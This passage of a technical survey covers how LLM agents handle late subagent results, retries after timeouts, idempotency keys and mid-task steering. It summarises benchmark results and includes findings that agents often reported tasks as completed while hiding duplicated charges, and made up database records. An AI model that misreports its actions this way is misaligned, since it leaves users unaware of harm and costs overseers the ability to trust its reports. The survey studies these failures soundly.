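| Partial result, then complete | 21.3 | 31.2 |
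| Late authoritative result | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Conflicting results | 31.2 | 41.5 |
| Stale result | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Change of scope | 57.5 | 69.4 |
| Delayed result, scarce resources | 60.7 | 85.9 |

Zeng and colleagues checked the scoring on three of the agents. Recovery programs written for each task scored between 96.4 and 98.8, so it is possible to satisfy the contracts. The agents scored between 3.7 and 16.1 when they continued without seeing the target result, and between 19.2 and 39.7 when they saw it, so they were clearly using the results, though not well.

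Zeng and colleagues also compared task success, meaning whether the finished work met all the task's goals, under asynchronous and batched delivery. In batched delivery, the main agent receives all the results together once every required subagent has stopped. The average success rate fell from 29.7% with batched delivery to 26.0% with asynchronous delivery, which is the drop mentioned earlier. All nine agents did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points, and eight of them used more tokens.

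Zeng and colleagues instructed three agents to rebuild the whole remaining plan after every subagent result. Response scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, while calls to the models rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. The instruction alone was clearly not enough to improve responses much. The researchers didn't track whether the agents followed it, so the experiment can't show whether replanning itself is of little use.

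### What the scores can and cannot show

The controller staged the arrivals, so the response scores indicate how well agents handle these situations, not how often the situations occur. Each task also tests only one result, while a real agent might have to deal with several at once. In the refund example, a late confirmation could arrive alongside an outdated stock figure.

The very low score for duplicates is the hardest to interpret. An agent scores zero if it ends its run before the target result arrives. This is reasonable when the missing result is an authoritative correction, but an agent that stopped after receiving the original report and finishing the work may have done nothing wrong by missing the duplicate. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule counts early endings together with poor responses. The scenarios also use different tasks, so the scores don't establish that agents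 handle duplicates worst.

These scores also don't show that agents usually repeat an action when a report arrives twice. In the example that Zeng and colleagues publish, the agent recorded twice that it had accepted the report, but the excerpt doesn't show it redoing any work.

The evidence for the drop in task success has a different weakness, because the subagents ran afresh in each mode and the main agents therefore weren't working from identical results. But all nine main agents did worse with asynchronous delivery. If each were equally likely to do better in either mode, that would happen only once in 512 experiments, so asynchronous delivery probably did lower success in this set-up.

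Misunderstanding late results may explain only part of the drop, because asynchronous delivery also lets an agent stop before its subagents have finished. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held one of two required sets of plans, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. With batched delivery, the same model received both sets and passed. A harness that kept the run open while required work was pending could have prevented this without any improvement in the model.

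In another task, a database recovery, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 ran SQLite before any report arrived, without first backing up or decoding the encrypted log. They then made up records based on assumptions, leaving one value at 100 when it should have been 150. With batched delivery, both examined the encrypted log first and recovered the data. No subagent gave them the full answer in either mode, so better handling of reports would not have been enough unless they also inspected the evidence before acting.

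### Environments that change by themselves

Async-RBench focuses on reports from subagents. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated phone where messages arrive and plans change while the agent works. The clock keeps running while the model thinks. The main benchmark has 800 scenarios, and the grader compares the agent's writes with those each scenario requires.

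The Adaptability scenarios test whether an agent revises its work when something changes. In an example from the *Gaia2* conference slides, the agent schedules a call with Kaitlyn for the next day and one with Adelaide for Friday. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn reschedules for Friday. The agent has to remove the outdated calendar entries, add Kaitlyn's Friday call and email Adelaide to ask for another time.

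Agents did worse at this than at following fixed instructions. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 69.2% of scenarios that required a long sequence of writes but only 40.4% of the Adaptability scenarios. It passed none of the Time scenarios, which require actions within set periods. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, its Time score rose to 34.4%. Slowness therefore caused much of the failure, but the model still failed about two-thirds of these scenarios without time pressure from its own thinking. Running tools in parallel saved time and tokens but didn't improve the success rate.

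Those results are from 2025, and as of June 2026 Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no entries from after September 2025. Jung and colleagues have since run all 800 scenarios with 15 combinations of model and harness. The best overall score was 62.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. GPT-5's scores on the same five categories average 48.2%. But no combination scored above 37.5% on Adaptability, less than the 42.1% Claude Sonnet 4 scored with extended thinking in the original tests.

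In one of these scenarios, the agent fills a shopping cart for a party and asks a friend to confirm the plan. The friend wants only items under $13 and wants the party to be on a Saturday. Someone else sends a second email that repeats the request as a distraction. The agent must remove three items, move the party and check out without acting on the second email. Only three of the 15 combinations succeeded.

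The old and new scores aren't strictly comparable, because Jung and colleagues used different harnesses and graded each run as a whole, while the original method judges an agent at its first message to the user. When they tried the original method with a harness called Hermes, every run of a Time scenario failed, even if the agent later finished on time. The change in grading may therefore explain part of the rise in the best Time score, from 8.5% in the original tests to 34.4% in the new ones. None of the newer models belongs to the GPT-6 family, so the results don't show how well models trained for asynchronous calls would do.

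The harness can considerably affect how well an agent adapts. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets subagents pause and ask the main agent for new instructions or tools, instead of reporting back only when they finish. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in the subagents, this raised the Adaptability score to 43.8%, from 25.0% for the best alternative. With Gemini 3 Flash, the score rose only from 28.1% to 31.3%. Each score is based on about 32 scenarios, so the gain with Gemini is one extra success.

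Checking in at fixed intervals worked less well. More frequent check-ins improved Adaptability, but they could interrupt the subagents' work and reduce overall success.

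## Idempotency: when a write can safely be repeated

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting an order's status to "paid" is idempotent, because the status is the same after two requests as after one. Adding $40 to a customer's balance is not, because two requests add $80. If $f$ is the change that the operation makes to a state $x$, idempotence means that:

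$$f(f(x)) = f(x)$$

For the status, both sides equal "paid". For the balance, the left side is $x + 80$ and the right side is $x + 40$.

Under this definition, an idempotent operation can return a different reply when it is repeated, as long as the effect is the same. For example, a service that refunds whole charges might confirm the first request and return an error for the second, because nothing is left to refund. The customer gets the same amount whether the request is sent once or twice, so the operation is idempotent. The $40 refund in the running example covers only part of an order, so the service could pay it twice if the request is repeated.

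A tool's name is a poor guide to whether it is idempotent. In slides for a developer summit, Munjal describes a tool called `ensure_user` that also replaced the user's access key on every call, so three retries locked out three integrations.

Even an idempotent write can do damage if a repeat arrives late. Suppose the agent sets an order to "paid" and the user then changes it to "disputed". If a delayed copy of the agent's request arrives after that, it sets the order back to "paid".

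Idempotence is separate from reversibility, which is whether an effect can be undone. Permanently deleting a file is idempotent but irreversible. A card charge is reversible, because the shop can refund it, but it isn't idempotent, because two requests charge the customer twice.

Idempotence alone does not guarantee that a write takes effect exactly once. It makes repeated requests harmless, but if no request arrives, the write never takes effect. An agent that needs exactly one effect has to keep sending the request until it receives a confirmation, which is safe only if repeats are harmless.

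### What a timeout can hide

The refund's timeout could mean that the call never executed, that it executed but the reply was lost, or that it was still in flight. A call that makes several changes could also stop partway. If the agent had requested four refunds in one call, two customers might already have their money.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, adds an outcome without a timeout. The network delivers the request twice, the service executes both copies, and the agent receives an ordinary success message.

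If the service never executed the refund, the agent has to send the request again. If the service did execute it, the agent should not resend it. If the service executed only half of a batch, the agent should send only the missing half. If the request is still in flight, the agent should not resend it, but a check of the order would show no refund, just as if the request had never arrived.

### How an idempotency key works

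An idempotency key lets the service recognise a repeat, so the agent doesn't need to know which outcome occurred:

1. The harness creates a unique key for the write and saves it, so that it still has the key if it crashes or resumes a paused run.
2. It sends the key along with the request.
3. The service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service performs the write and stores the key with the result.
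4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without performing the write again.

When an agent repeats an idempotent refund call, the second call returns the same refund ID as the first and moves no more money, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026).

The service also has to handle two copies of a request that arrive together, because both might pass the lookup before either has stored the key. It needs a rule for a key reused with a different request, too. The payment company Stripe, whose rules Li copied for a simulated billing service, rejects such requests. Otherwise, an agent that reused the key from a $40 refund for a $60 refund might receive the old $40 confirmation.

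*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests how models decide what to do after a timeout, and sets out when an idempotency key prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice. The repeat must be the same operation with the same contents, and it must arrive while the service still stores the key, which was 24 hours in the paper's tests. If the first attempt was sent without a key, adding one to the second doesn't prevent duplication.

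If the payment service did accept keys and the user still wanted the refund, the customer would end up with these totals:

| What happened to the first request | Agent resends with no key | Agent resends with the original key | Agent doesn't resend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed, and never will be | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Executed, but the reply never arrived | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| Still in flight, and executes later | $80 | $40 | $40 |

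### Why checking first is not enough

Without a key, the obvious approach is to check whether the write happened and repeat it only if it did not. Li proved that this approach cannot guarantee a single effect when nobody knows how long a request can stay in flight. The proof has five premises:

1. The write is not idempotent and the service accepts no key for it.
2. The call times out at time $t_0$.
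3. There are two possible worlds. In the "absent" world, the service never executes the request. In the "late" world, it executes the request at $t_0 + \delta$.
4. The agent can act only on what it observes, and a change becomes visible only after a lag of $\lambda$, which may be zero.
5. In the absent world, the agent always completes the task within a time $T$ after the timeout.

In the absent world, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again, so it must do so by $t_0 + T$. In the late world, the original request has no visible effect until $t_0 + \delta + \lambda$. If $\delta$ is longer than $T$, every check the agent makes before resending gives the same result in both worlds. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and resends the request in the late world too. The original then executes as well, so the write happens twice. (Li states the result for $\delta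 > T + \lambda$, which is more than the argument needs.)

If the agent eventually stops waiting and resends the write, a long enough delay will cause a duplicate, no matter how often the agent checks and even if it waits for hours.

An agent that never resends cannot cause a duplicate, but it leaves the task undone if the first request never arrived. Despite the proof, the agent can avoid both problems if it has information that an ordinary check does not provide. It could ask a person who can see the service's internal records, or the service could offer a lookup that distinguishes a pending request from one that has ended without effect. The service could also guarantee a maximum in-flight time $\Delta$, and the agent could then wait until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$ and rely on a single check.

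Li's second proof shows that reusing one key is enough to make a request take effect exactly once. It assumes that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. Every copy carries that key, including the original if it is still in flight and any duplicate delivered by the network, so at most one copy takes effect, and the acknowledgement confirms that at least one did.

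In practice, this proof also requires the first attempt to carry the key and the service to keep the key until the last copy of the request has arrived. The service must also answer eventually. Otherwise, the agent knows that the write happened at most once, but not whether it happened at all.

Liu and colleagues turn the same reasoning into a test for whether a retry is justified. Let $W$ be the set of all worlds consistent with what the agent has seen and what the service guarantees:

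$$\text{justified} \iff \text{the key protects the retry} \;\lor\; \forall w \in W: \text{ended}(w) \land \text{no effect}(w)$$

Without an idempotency key, an agent can safely repeat a write only if it knows that the original request has ended and had no effect. An empty lookup does not establish this, so resending the refund is unsafe even when the customer happens to receive the right amount.

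### The two proofs and the $40 refund

Suppose first that the user never changed the request. The agent looks up the order every few seconds, finds no refund, and sends the refund request again at 41 seconds, half a minute after the timeout. The customer receives $40 if the first request never arrived, but $80 if the service had queued it and pays it at 60 seconds. Every lookup before 41 seconds would have shown no refund in either case. Waiting five minutes would have avoided this duplicate, but not one caused by a six-minute delay.

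If the payment service accepted idempotency keys and the first request had included one, the agent could have resent the refund request with the same key at 12 seconds without checking anything first.

But the user now wants store credit, and a key helps much less with that. Resending the refund under its original key would show whether the service had already paid it, but if the first request never arrived, the service would now pay a refund the user no longer wants. The service also wouldn't treat the credit as a repeat of the refund, because it is a different operation. A key makes it safe to repeat a write, but to replace it safely with a different one, the agent still needs to know what happened to the first.

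### The LIMBO experiments

Li built a sandbox called LIMBO to measure how often agents duplicate writes when these faults occur. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents do routine office work in it, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then telling the finance team. LIMBO attaches a fault to one of the agent's writes and grades the run against a ledger of every effect that took place. A duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it, because the customer was still charged twice.

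Only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept idempotency keys. Some services' listings lag by two or three minutes, and one social platform has no listing. Agents can also wait, or ask a simulated operator who sees the true state and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

LIMBO has twelve fault modes. Four are timeouts in which the service either never executed the write or executed it at once, 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or after a random delay of 40 seconds to two hours. Two are server errors, one of which is returned even though the write took effect. One is a batch that times out half-finished, and one is a successful request that the network delivers twice. The remaining four are plain failures: a brief outage, a long outage, a rate limit, and a renamed field that makes the service reject the call.

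Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five providers. Most used a minimal harness, but one experiment compared it with three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the main experiment, agents duplicated writes at these rates:

| What the agent saw | What had happened | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Executed, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
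| Server error | Executed | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout | In flight, executed at 90 seconds | 56% | 70–71% |
| Success | Delivered and executed twice | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its planned episodes, so Li left it out of the combined figures.

Frontier models handled lost replies well because they checked whether a write had succeeded before resending it. When the request was still in flight, the same check led to duplicates because the write had not yet taken effect. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 announced a software release on a simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement, posted it again and reported the task as completed. The first post then appeared at 90 seconds, duplicating the announcement. GPT-6 Astra asked the operator after the same fault in the same task, and the announcement appeared only once. Among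 the six frontier models, Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for requests in flight, at 25%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 72%.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate. Almost all of them were using listings that lag, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. But the lag starts only when the write takes effect, which happened after the error.

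Being able to check whether a write had succeeded sometimes led to more duplicates. Frontier models duplicated 28% of the affected non-idempotent writes when an up-to-date listing was available and 31% when the listing lagged, but only 13% when there was no listing. With no listing, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes. This suggests that agents trust an empty listing too much, but it isn't a reason to remove listings, because the result comes from a single social platform and an operator who is always right.

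The percentages describe what happens after a fault and don't measure how often real payment services leave requests in flight. The tasks also included an instruction to perform each action exactly once, which made agents more careful. When Li removed that instruction, the duplicate rate for in-flight requests rose from 58% to 71%. For faults that an immediate check can resolve, it rose from 12% to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models.

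#### Keys on every write

Li then changed the services so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key, and left everything else the same. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for requests in flight, and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. The agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, without being forced to.

The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents retried an in-flight request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries caused a duplicate. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused a duplicate.

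#### How long an agent would have to wait

Another experiment tested waiting as an alternative. When an agent tried to repeat a write with an unknown outcome, the harness held the repeat for a set time, checked the service, and let the repeat through only if the write had still not happened. "Success" here means that the task ended correctly and no write happened twice:

| Approach | Success, fixed 90-second delay | Average time | Success, delay of 40 s to 2 h | Average time |
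|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 60 seconds | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 min | not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |

When the delay was fixed, waiting two minutes worked better than using idempotency keys, because the agents sometimes misused the keys. So waiting is a good remedy when a service's documented limit on delays is short and reliable. When delays varied, an hour's wait outlasted only 82% of them and worked less well than keys. A wait of a little over two hours would have outlasted them all, but only because Li capped the delays at two hours. None of the simulated services documented a limit, and Li notes that few real ones do.

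#### Duplicates that agents reported as success

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes ended with at least one duplicate. In 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, so a user reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

The models are somewhat less at fault than this suggests. Judging by Li's rates, nearly half of these episodes were requests delivered twice, where the agent received a normal success message and had nothing to report. The omission is much harder to excuse after a timeout, because the agent had evidence that the outcome of one attempt was unknown and could have mentioned it.

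#### Planned and exploratory results

Li registered six hypotheses before the main experiment, and the evidence supported three. First, non-idempotent writes were more likely to be duplicated than other writes when the listing lagged or was missing. Second, agents that checked the listing before resending after a lost reply duplicated 13.4% of writes when it lagged, against 0.8% when it was up to date. Third, agents often reported duplicates as success.

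The other three predictions did less well. Li expected the service's contract, meaning what it offers and promises, to explain more of the duplicates than the choice of model. That held overall but not for every kind of fault, and the harness mattered less than predicted. A protective layer in the harness did not bring duplicates down to 2% unless the services also accepted idempotency keys. The test of whether agents take equal risks with reversible and irreversible writes was inconclusive. Agents sent irreversible writes again without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones, so there was no sign of extra caution.

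Li later added the experiments with keys on every write, the waiting experiment and the removal of the "exactly once" sentence, so these are exploratory. I would not discount the result for keys much for that reason, because the drop was very large and the second proof predicts it. The exact success rates for waiting are less reliable because they depend on the delays Li chose.

### Model, harness or service

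A developer could try to prevent duplicates in the model, the harness or the service, and Li's results suggest that the best place depends on the fault. When an immediate check can reveal the outcome of a write, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. When a check cannot reveal the outcome, the model accounted for 8% and the service's contract for 81%.

A better model therefore helps with lost replies and misleading errors. It also helps when it can't find out what happened, provided it asks a person. Advice in the prompt did little for models that already checked. Adding five sentences on safe retries raised the weakest of four models from 59% to 67% of faulty episodes completed without a duplicate, but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77%.

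A model may fail to use the right idempotency key even when the prompt explains it clearly. Liu and colleagues told models that a call had timed out, gave them its original key and explained exactly what the key guaranteed. When the prompt showed only that key, GPT-5.6 Luna used it in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also showed a useless key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original key in only 10 decisions, retried with the useless one in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the useless key was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39. The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test covered four invented software tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show how often Luna would err in normal use. But if the harness attaches the key itself, the model doesn't have to choose one.

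The harness can also cause duplicates by retrying calls automatically, as many software libraries do after a timeout or server error. When Li added such retries to the harness, the share of faulty episodes completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness had already repeated the call before the model saw any error.

A more careful layer, which Li calls the guard, checked before allowing a repeat, attached keys where the service accepted them, and reported unknown outcomes to the model. It raised the weakest model from 59% to 76%. But with requests in flight, it raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicates from 50% to 71%. The guard had told the model that it would check before any retry, and the model then asked the operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%. The guard's check could not detect requests in flight either.

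Duplicate rates varied little between harnesses, at 27% to 30% for Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI and 26% for the minimal harness. Once every write accepted idempotency keys, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of the four.

Li also tested an ideal harness that could observe every request in flight, which no real one can. With the original services, it still completed only 87% of the faulty episodes without a duplicate, mainly because it could not stop the network from delivering a request twice. Only the service can discard the second copy, so the service has to enforce idempotency. The harness should create the idempotency key, save it and reuse it for retries. The model still has to decide whether the write is wanted at all, and report when the outcome is unknown.

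### When a second call is not a retry

Before it can reuse a key, the harness has to work out whether a new call repeats an old one. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose a wrapper that calculates the key from the call:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent ID}, \text{action type}, \text{payload}, \text{time bucket})$$

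A hash turns its inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the period in which the agent makes it, such as a particular minute.

After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper waits and checks whether the intended result is in place. If it is, the wrapper reports success. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again. If the result is missing, it resends the request with the same key, which is safe if the service enforces keys. A repeat may not be safe if the model makes the call again after reading an error, or the harness does so after a crash, because the wrapper then recalculates the key.

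Suppose each bucket lasts a minute and the model calls the tool again 11 seconds after the agent sends the refund. The two calls fall in different buckets about 18% of the time, in which case the retry gets a new key and the service could pay $80. With hour-long buckets, they would fall in different buckets only about 0.3% of the time.

But wider buckets cause the opposite error. Suppose the customer returned two $40 items from the order, and the agent requests the refunds ten minutes apart. The requests have the same content, so if they fall in the same hour-long bucket, they share a key and the service answers the second with the confirmation of the first. The customer is $40 short, and the agent has a success message for a refund that wasn't made. No bucket width avoids both errors, because the time between two calls doesn't show whether the user wanted one refund or two.

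Hashing the payload is also fragile because, as tianpan.co points out, a model that retries may round the amount differently, write the currency in lower case or change a word in a memo. Any of these changes gives a new hash and a new key. The blog recommends deriving the key from the structure of the agent's run instead of from text the model wrote.

The call ID would be one such source, but it covers only retries by the harness, since a new call from the model has a new ID. A safer design gives each intended write its own key and records that key in the registry of pending work. While the outcome of `refund_1` is unknown, the harness could treat any similar refund on that order as a retry and send it under the saved key. Before issuing a second refund, the harness would need an explicit sign that the user wants one, such as a separate return number, and it should ask the user if there is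 none.

Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper in 300 simulated runs with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest level of faults, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% in the first task and from 76% to 20% in the second. The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the prompt for the agent without it said to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li tried the same verify-before-retry idea on models that were free to check for themselves, and it made almost no difference to the frontier models.

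In a separate test, Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The version without retries had about 80% success and 20% duplicates, against 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. The difference is small and the test covered one task, but like Li's first proof, the result suggests that a check that finds nothing is weak grounds for sending a write again.

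### What an idempotency hint guarantees

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets servers mark a tool as idempotent with `idempotentHint`. The MCP documentation defines this hint as true if calling the tool repeatedly with the same arguments has no additional effect on its environment. In a post on such markers, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project gives "safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a harness could conclude from the hint.

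The default is false, so a harness should assume an unmarked tool is unsafe to repeat. The project acknowledges that many servers omit the markers and that harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A true value is only a claim by whoever wrote the server. The protocol doesn't test it, and harnesses must treat it as untrusted unless they trust the server. A developer could mark `ensure_user` as idempotent in good faith, and repeating the call could still lock people out. The hint also doesn't provide an idempotency key, so it can mark "set status to paid" as safe to repeat but can't make a $40 refund safe to repeat.

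*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, warns that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. The client, the part of the harness that connects to the server, is responsible for it, and the guide notes that developers may overlook this. Li proposes that protocols like MCP add a standard argument for an idempotency key to tools that aren't idempotent, a status check for every write, and documented limits on lag and in-flight time.

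The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made it more important that writes can be repeated safely. Earlier versions let a client reconnect to a reply that had broken off. According to the changelog, a broken connection now loses the request in flight, and the client must issue it again under a new request ID, so the server can't use request IDs to recognise the repeat. The rule has no exception for writes, and the changelog lists no idempotency key among the additions.

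The first request may also still be running. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation, but stopping the work as soon as practical is only recommended. If the connection broke just after the payment service queued the $40 refund, a client that followed the rule would send a second refund request, and the service could not detect that it was a repeat.

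## Steering: changing the instructions of a running agent

An idempotency key would make it safe to repeat the $40 refund. But at 6 seconds the user asks for something else: "give store credit instead". What that message can still change depends on when the model reads it and on what the agent has already started. A harness can handle a message that arrives during a turn in four ways:

- **Queueing:** the harness holds the message until the current turn ends, then starts a new turn with it.
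- **Steering:** the harness adds the message to the conversation at the next safe point in the current turn, usually just before its next request to the model. The agent continues from where it is.
- **Restarting:** the harness ends the turn and begins the task again with the corrected instructions, discarding some or all of the agent's progress.
- **Aborting:** the harness ends the turn and puts nothing in its place.

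All four change only what the agent does next, and none of them reverses a write.

The GitHub Copilot SDK, a kit for building agents on GitHub's coding assistant, lets developers choose between queueing and steering for each message. In the default mode, `enqueue`, each message waits in a queue and then gets its own full turn. In `immediate` mode, the SDK inserts the message before the next request to the model. If the agent has committed to a tool call, that call finishes first. If the turn ends before the SDK can insert the message, it moves to the front of the queue. GitHub recommends queueing for most messages and steering for corrections. For a significant change of direction, it suggests aborting and starting again, because several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse.

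Other products make this choice for the user. GitHub Copilot's command-line version treats anything the user types during a task as steering and has no separate queue. Claude Code queues a message sent during a turn, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the model reads it as soon as the running tool calls finish, often within the same turn. This counts as steering under the definitions above. Interrupting Claude Code is a separate action that discards the rest of the turn's work.

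*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent trained to handle messages according to their content. If a message only clarifies the task, the agent updates the affected entries on its task board and redoes the work that depends on them. If the message changes the objective, the system starts a new task but keeps files and findings that are still valid, which falls between steering and restarting. If the user only asks about progress, the agent answers briefly while the work continues.

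Some evidence supports keeping unrelated requests out of a task in progress. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had seven coding agents leave a task unfinished, work on four others in the same repository and then return to it. Their completion rate was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than when they worked without switching. But in the comparison runs, the agents had only the one task, so the experiment doesn't show how much holding the other four until the first was finished would have helped.

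### OpenAI's steering protocol

OpenAI's version works only over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. It has four steps:

1. While the model is responding, the application sends a `response.steer` message with the user's text and the ID of the response to steer.
2. The server replies with `response.steer.accepted`, which means that it has queued the text. The model has not read it yet.
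3. The server finishes the current output item, such as a message or a tool call, and any OpenAI-hosted tool work that is already running.
4. The server ends the response, marks it incomplete with the reason "steered", and automatically starts a new response that includes the user's text.

An application that showed the user "correction applied" at step 2 would do so too early, possibly by a long time if a hosted tool is slow.

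The new response inherits the settings of the old one, but limits on tokens and tool calls apply to each response separately. If a developer allows ten tool calls per response and the user steers twice, the agent could make up to thirty in total. A developer who wants a limit on the whole task has to count the calls across responses.

If the model has called one of the application's own tools, the server may need the result before it can continue. It then keeps the user's text in the queue and sends `response.steer.pending` with a list of the results or approvals it is waiting for. When the application supplies them, the server puts the user's text before them in the conversation. In the refund example, "give store credit instead" would appear before the result of the refund call, even though the agent made the call first. The model could wrongly infer from this order that the refund was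 issued after the correction. The harness can prevent this by including the time of the call in the result.

Queued text exists only on the current connection and can be lost if that connection drops. OpenAI tells developers to keep their own record of steering messages and compare it with the conversation's history before resending any. The steering message has no field for an idempotency key, so an application that resends "refund another $10" without checking could give the model the instruction twice, much as retrying the refund after a timeout could repeat it.

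### What "give store credit instead" achieves at 6 seconds

OpenAI's steering doesn't cancel the refund call that is already running, and the other three methods can't recall the request either. The methods differ in what happens to the email and the credit:

| Method | When the model reads the correction | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | After the turn ends, at 21 seconds or later | The customer may already have an email announcing a refund |
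| Steering, ordinary parallel calls | At 21 seconds, when both calls have returned | The agent can still change the email |
| Steering, asynchronous calls | Just after 6 seconds | The agent can change the email and prepare for the credit |
| Restarting | Immediately, in a new run | The new run may issue the credit without knowing about the refund |
| Aborting | Never | The customer gets no email and no credit, but may get the refund |

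Restarting is the most dangerous option here, although it looks the cleanest. Unless the harness keeps a separate registry of pending work, the agent's only record of the refund request is in the conversation. A new run that starts with only "give the customer $40 in store credit" gives the agent no reason to check for a refund.

A well-behaved agent that reads the correction just after 6 seconds would rewrite the email draft and hold the credit. It would also tell the user that the refund request has already gone out, since the user may not know this and might want to choose again. Steering is useful here, but it achieves what the user asked for only if the refund fails.

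If the agent had checked the stock first and left the refund until last, the same message would have replaced the refund completely. So steering works best when agents leave the writes that are hardest to undo until late in the task.

The harness can also help by checking for unread messages just before each write operation. Suppose the user's correction arrives while the model is still generating the refund call. Under OpenAI's protocol, the server finishes the call and passes it to the application, which could run it even though the correction is waiting. A harness that made this check could instead return "not run, because the user has changed the request" as the result, and the model would then read the correction before any money moved.

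### Updates in the middle of reasoning

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025), an early study, tested mid-reasoning corrections on open-weight models without tools. The researchers stopped the models between 10% and 90% of the way through their reasoning on maths and programming problems, then inserted an update needed to get the right answer, such as a correction to the range of possible scores in a contest.

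Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. When it came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors came from what Wu and colleagues call "self-doubt": the model questioned whether the update was correct and continued with the original problem. They added a sentence in the model's own voice saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on two easier sets of maths questions but helped less with competition maths and programming. The sentence would presumably make a forged update more convincing too, so a harness should add it only to messages that really come from the user.

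Even a request to hurry could lower accuracy, by up to 30% on the harder problems, because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers.

Continuing after an update usually took less reasoning than starting again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS used at most 110% of the reasoning it needed without an update. This supports steering over restarting when the model has only been thinking, because it has changed nothing outside the conversation that would need undoing.

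### InterruptBench

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that act on websites. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on five kinds of site, including a map, a forum and an online shop. For each task, a language model wrote an altered first request and a follow-up message that restores the original meaning. An *addition* supplies a missing detail, a *revision* corrects a wrong one, and a *retraction* removes an unnecessary condition. The correct answer is therefore the same as in the original task, which makes results easy to check.

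The agent first carries out the altered request from start to finish. The test then replays the first 60% of those actions, inserts the follow-up message and lets the agent continue. Success depends on how many further actions the researchers allow:

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}[\tau_i \le k]$$

$N$ is the number of tasks, and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent takes after the message before completing task $i$. The term $\mathbb{I}[\tau_i \le k]$ is 1 if the agent completes task $i$ within $k$ actions and 0 otherwise, so $SR(10)$ is the share of tasks it completes within ten actions of the message.

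Success rose quickly up to about ten actions and then levelled off. With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% after ten actions and 55% after thirty. The table gives final success rates, calculated from the paper's counts of paired runs. The figures in brackets are for runs in which the agent never received the message:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
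| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
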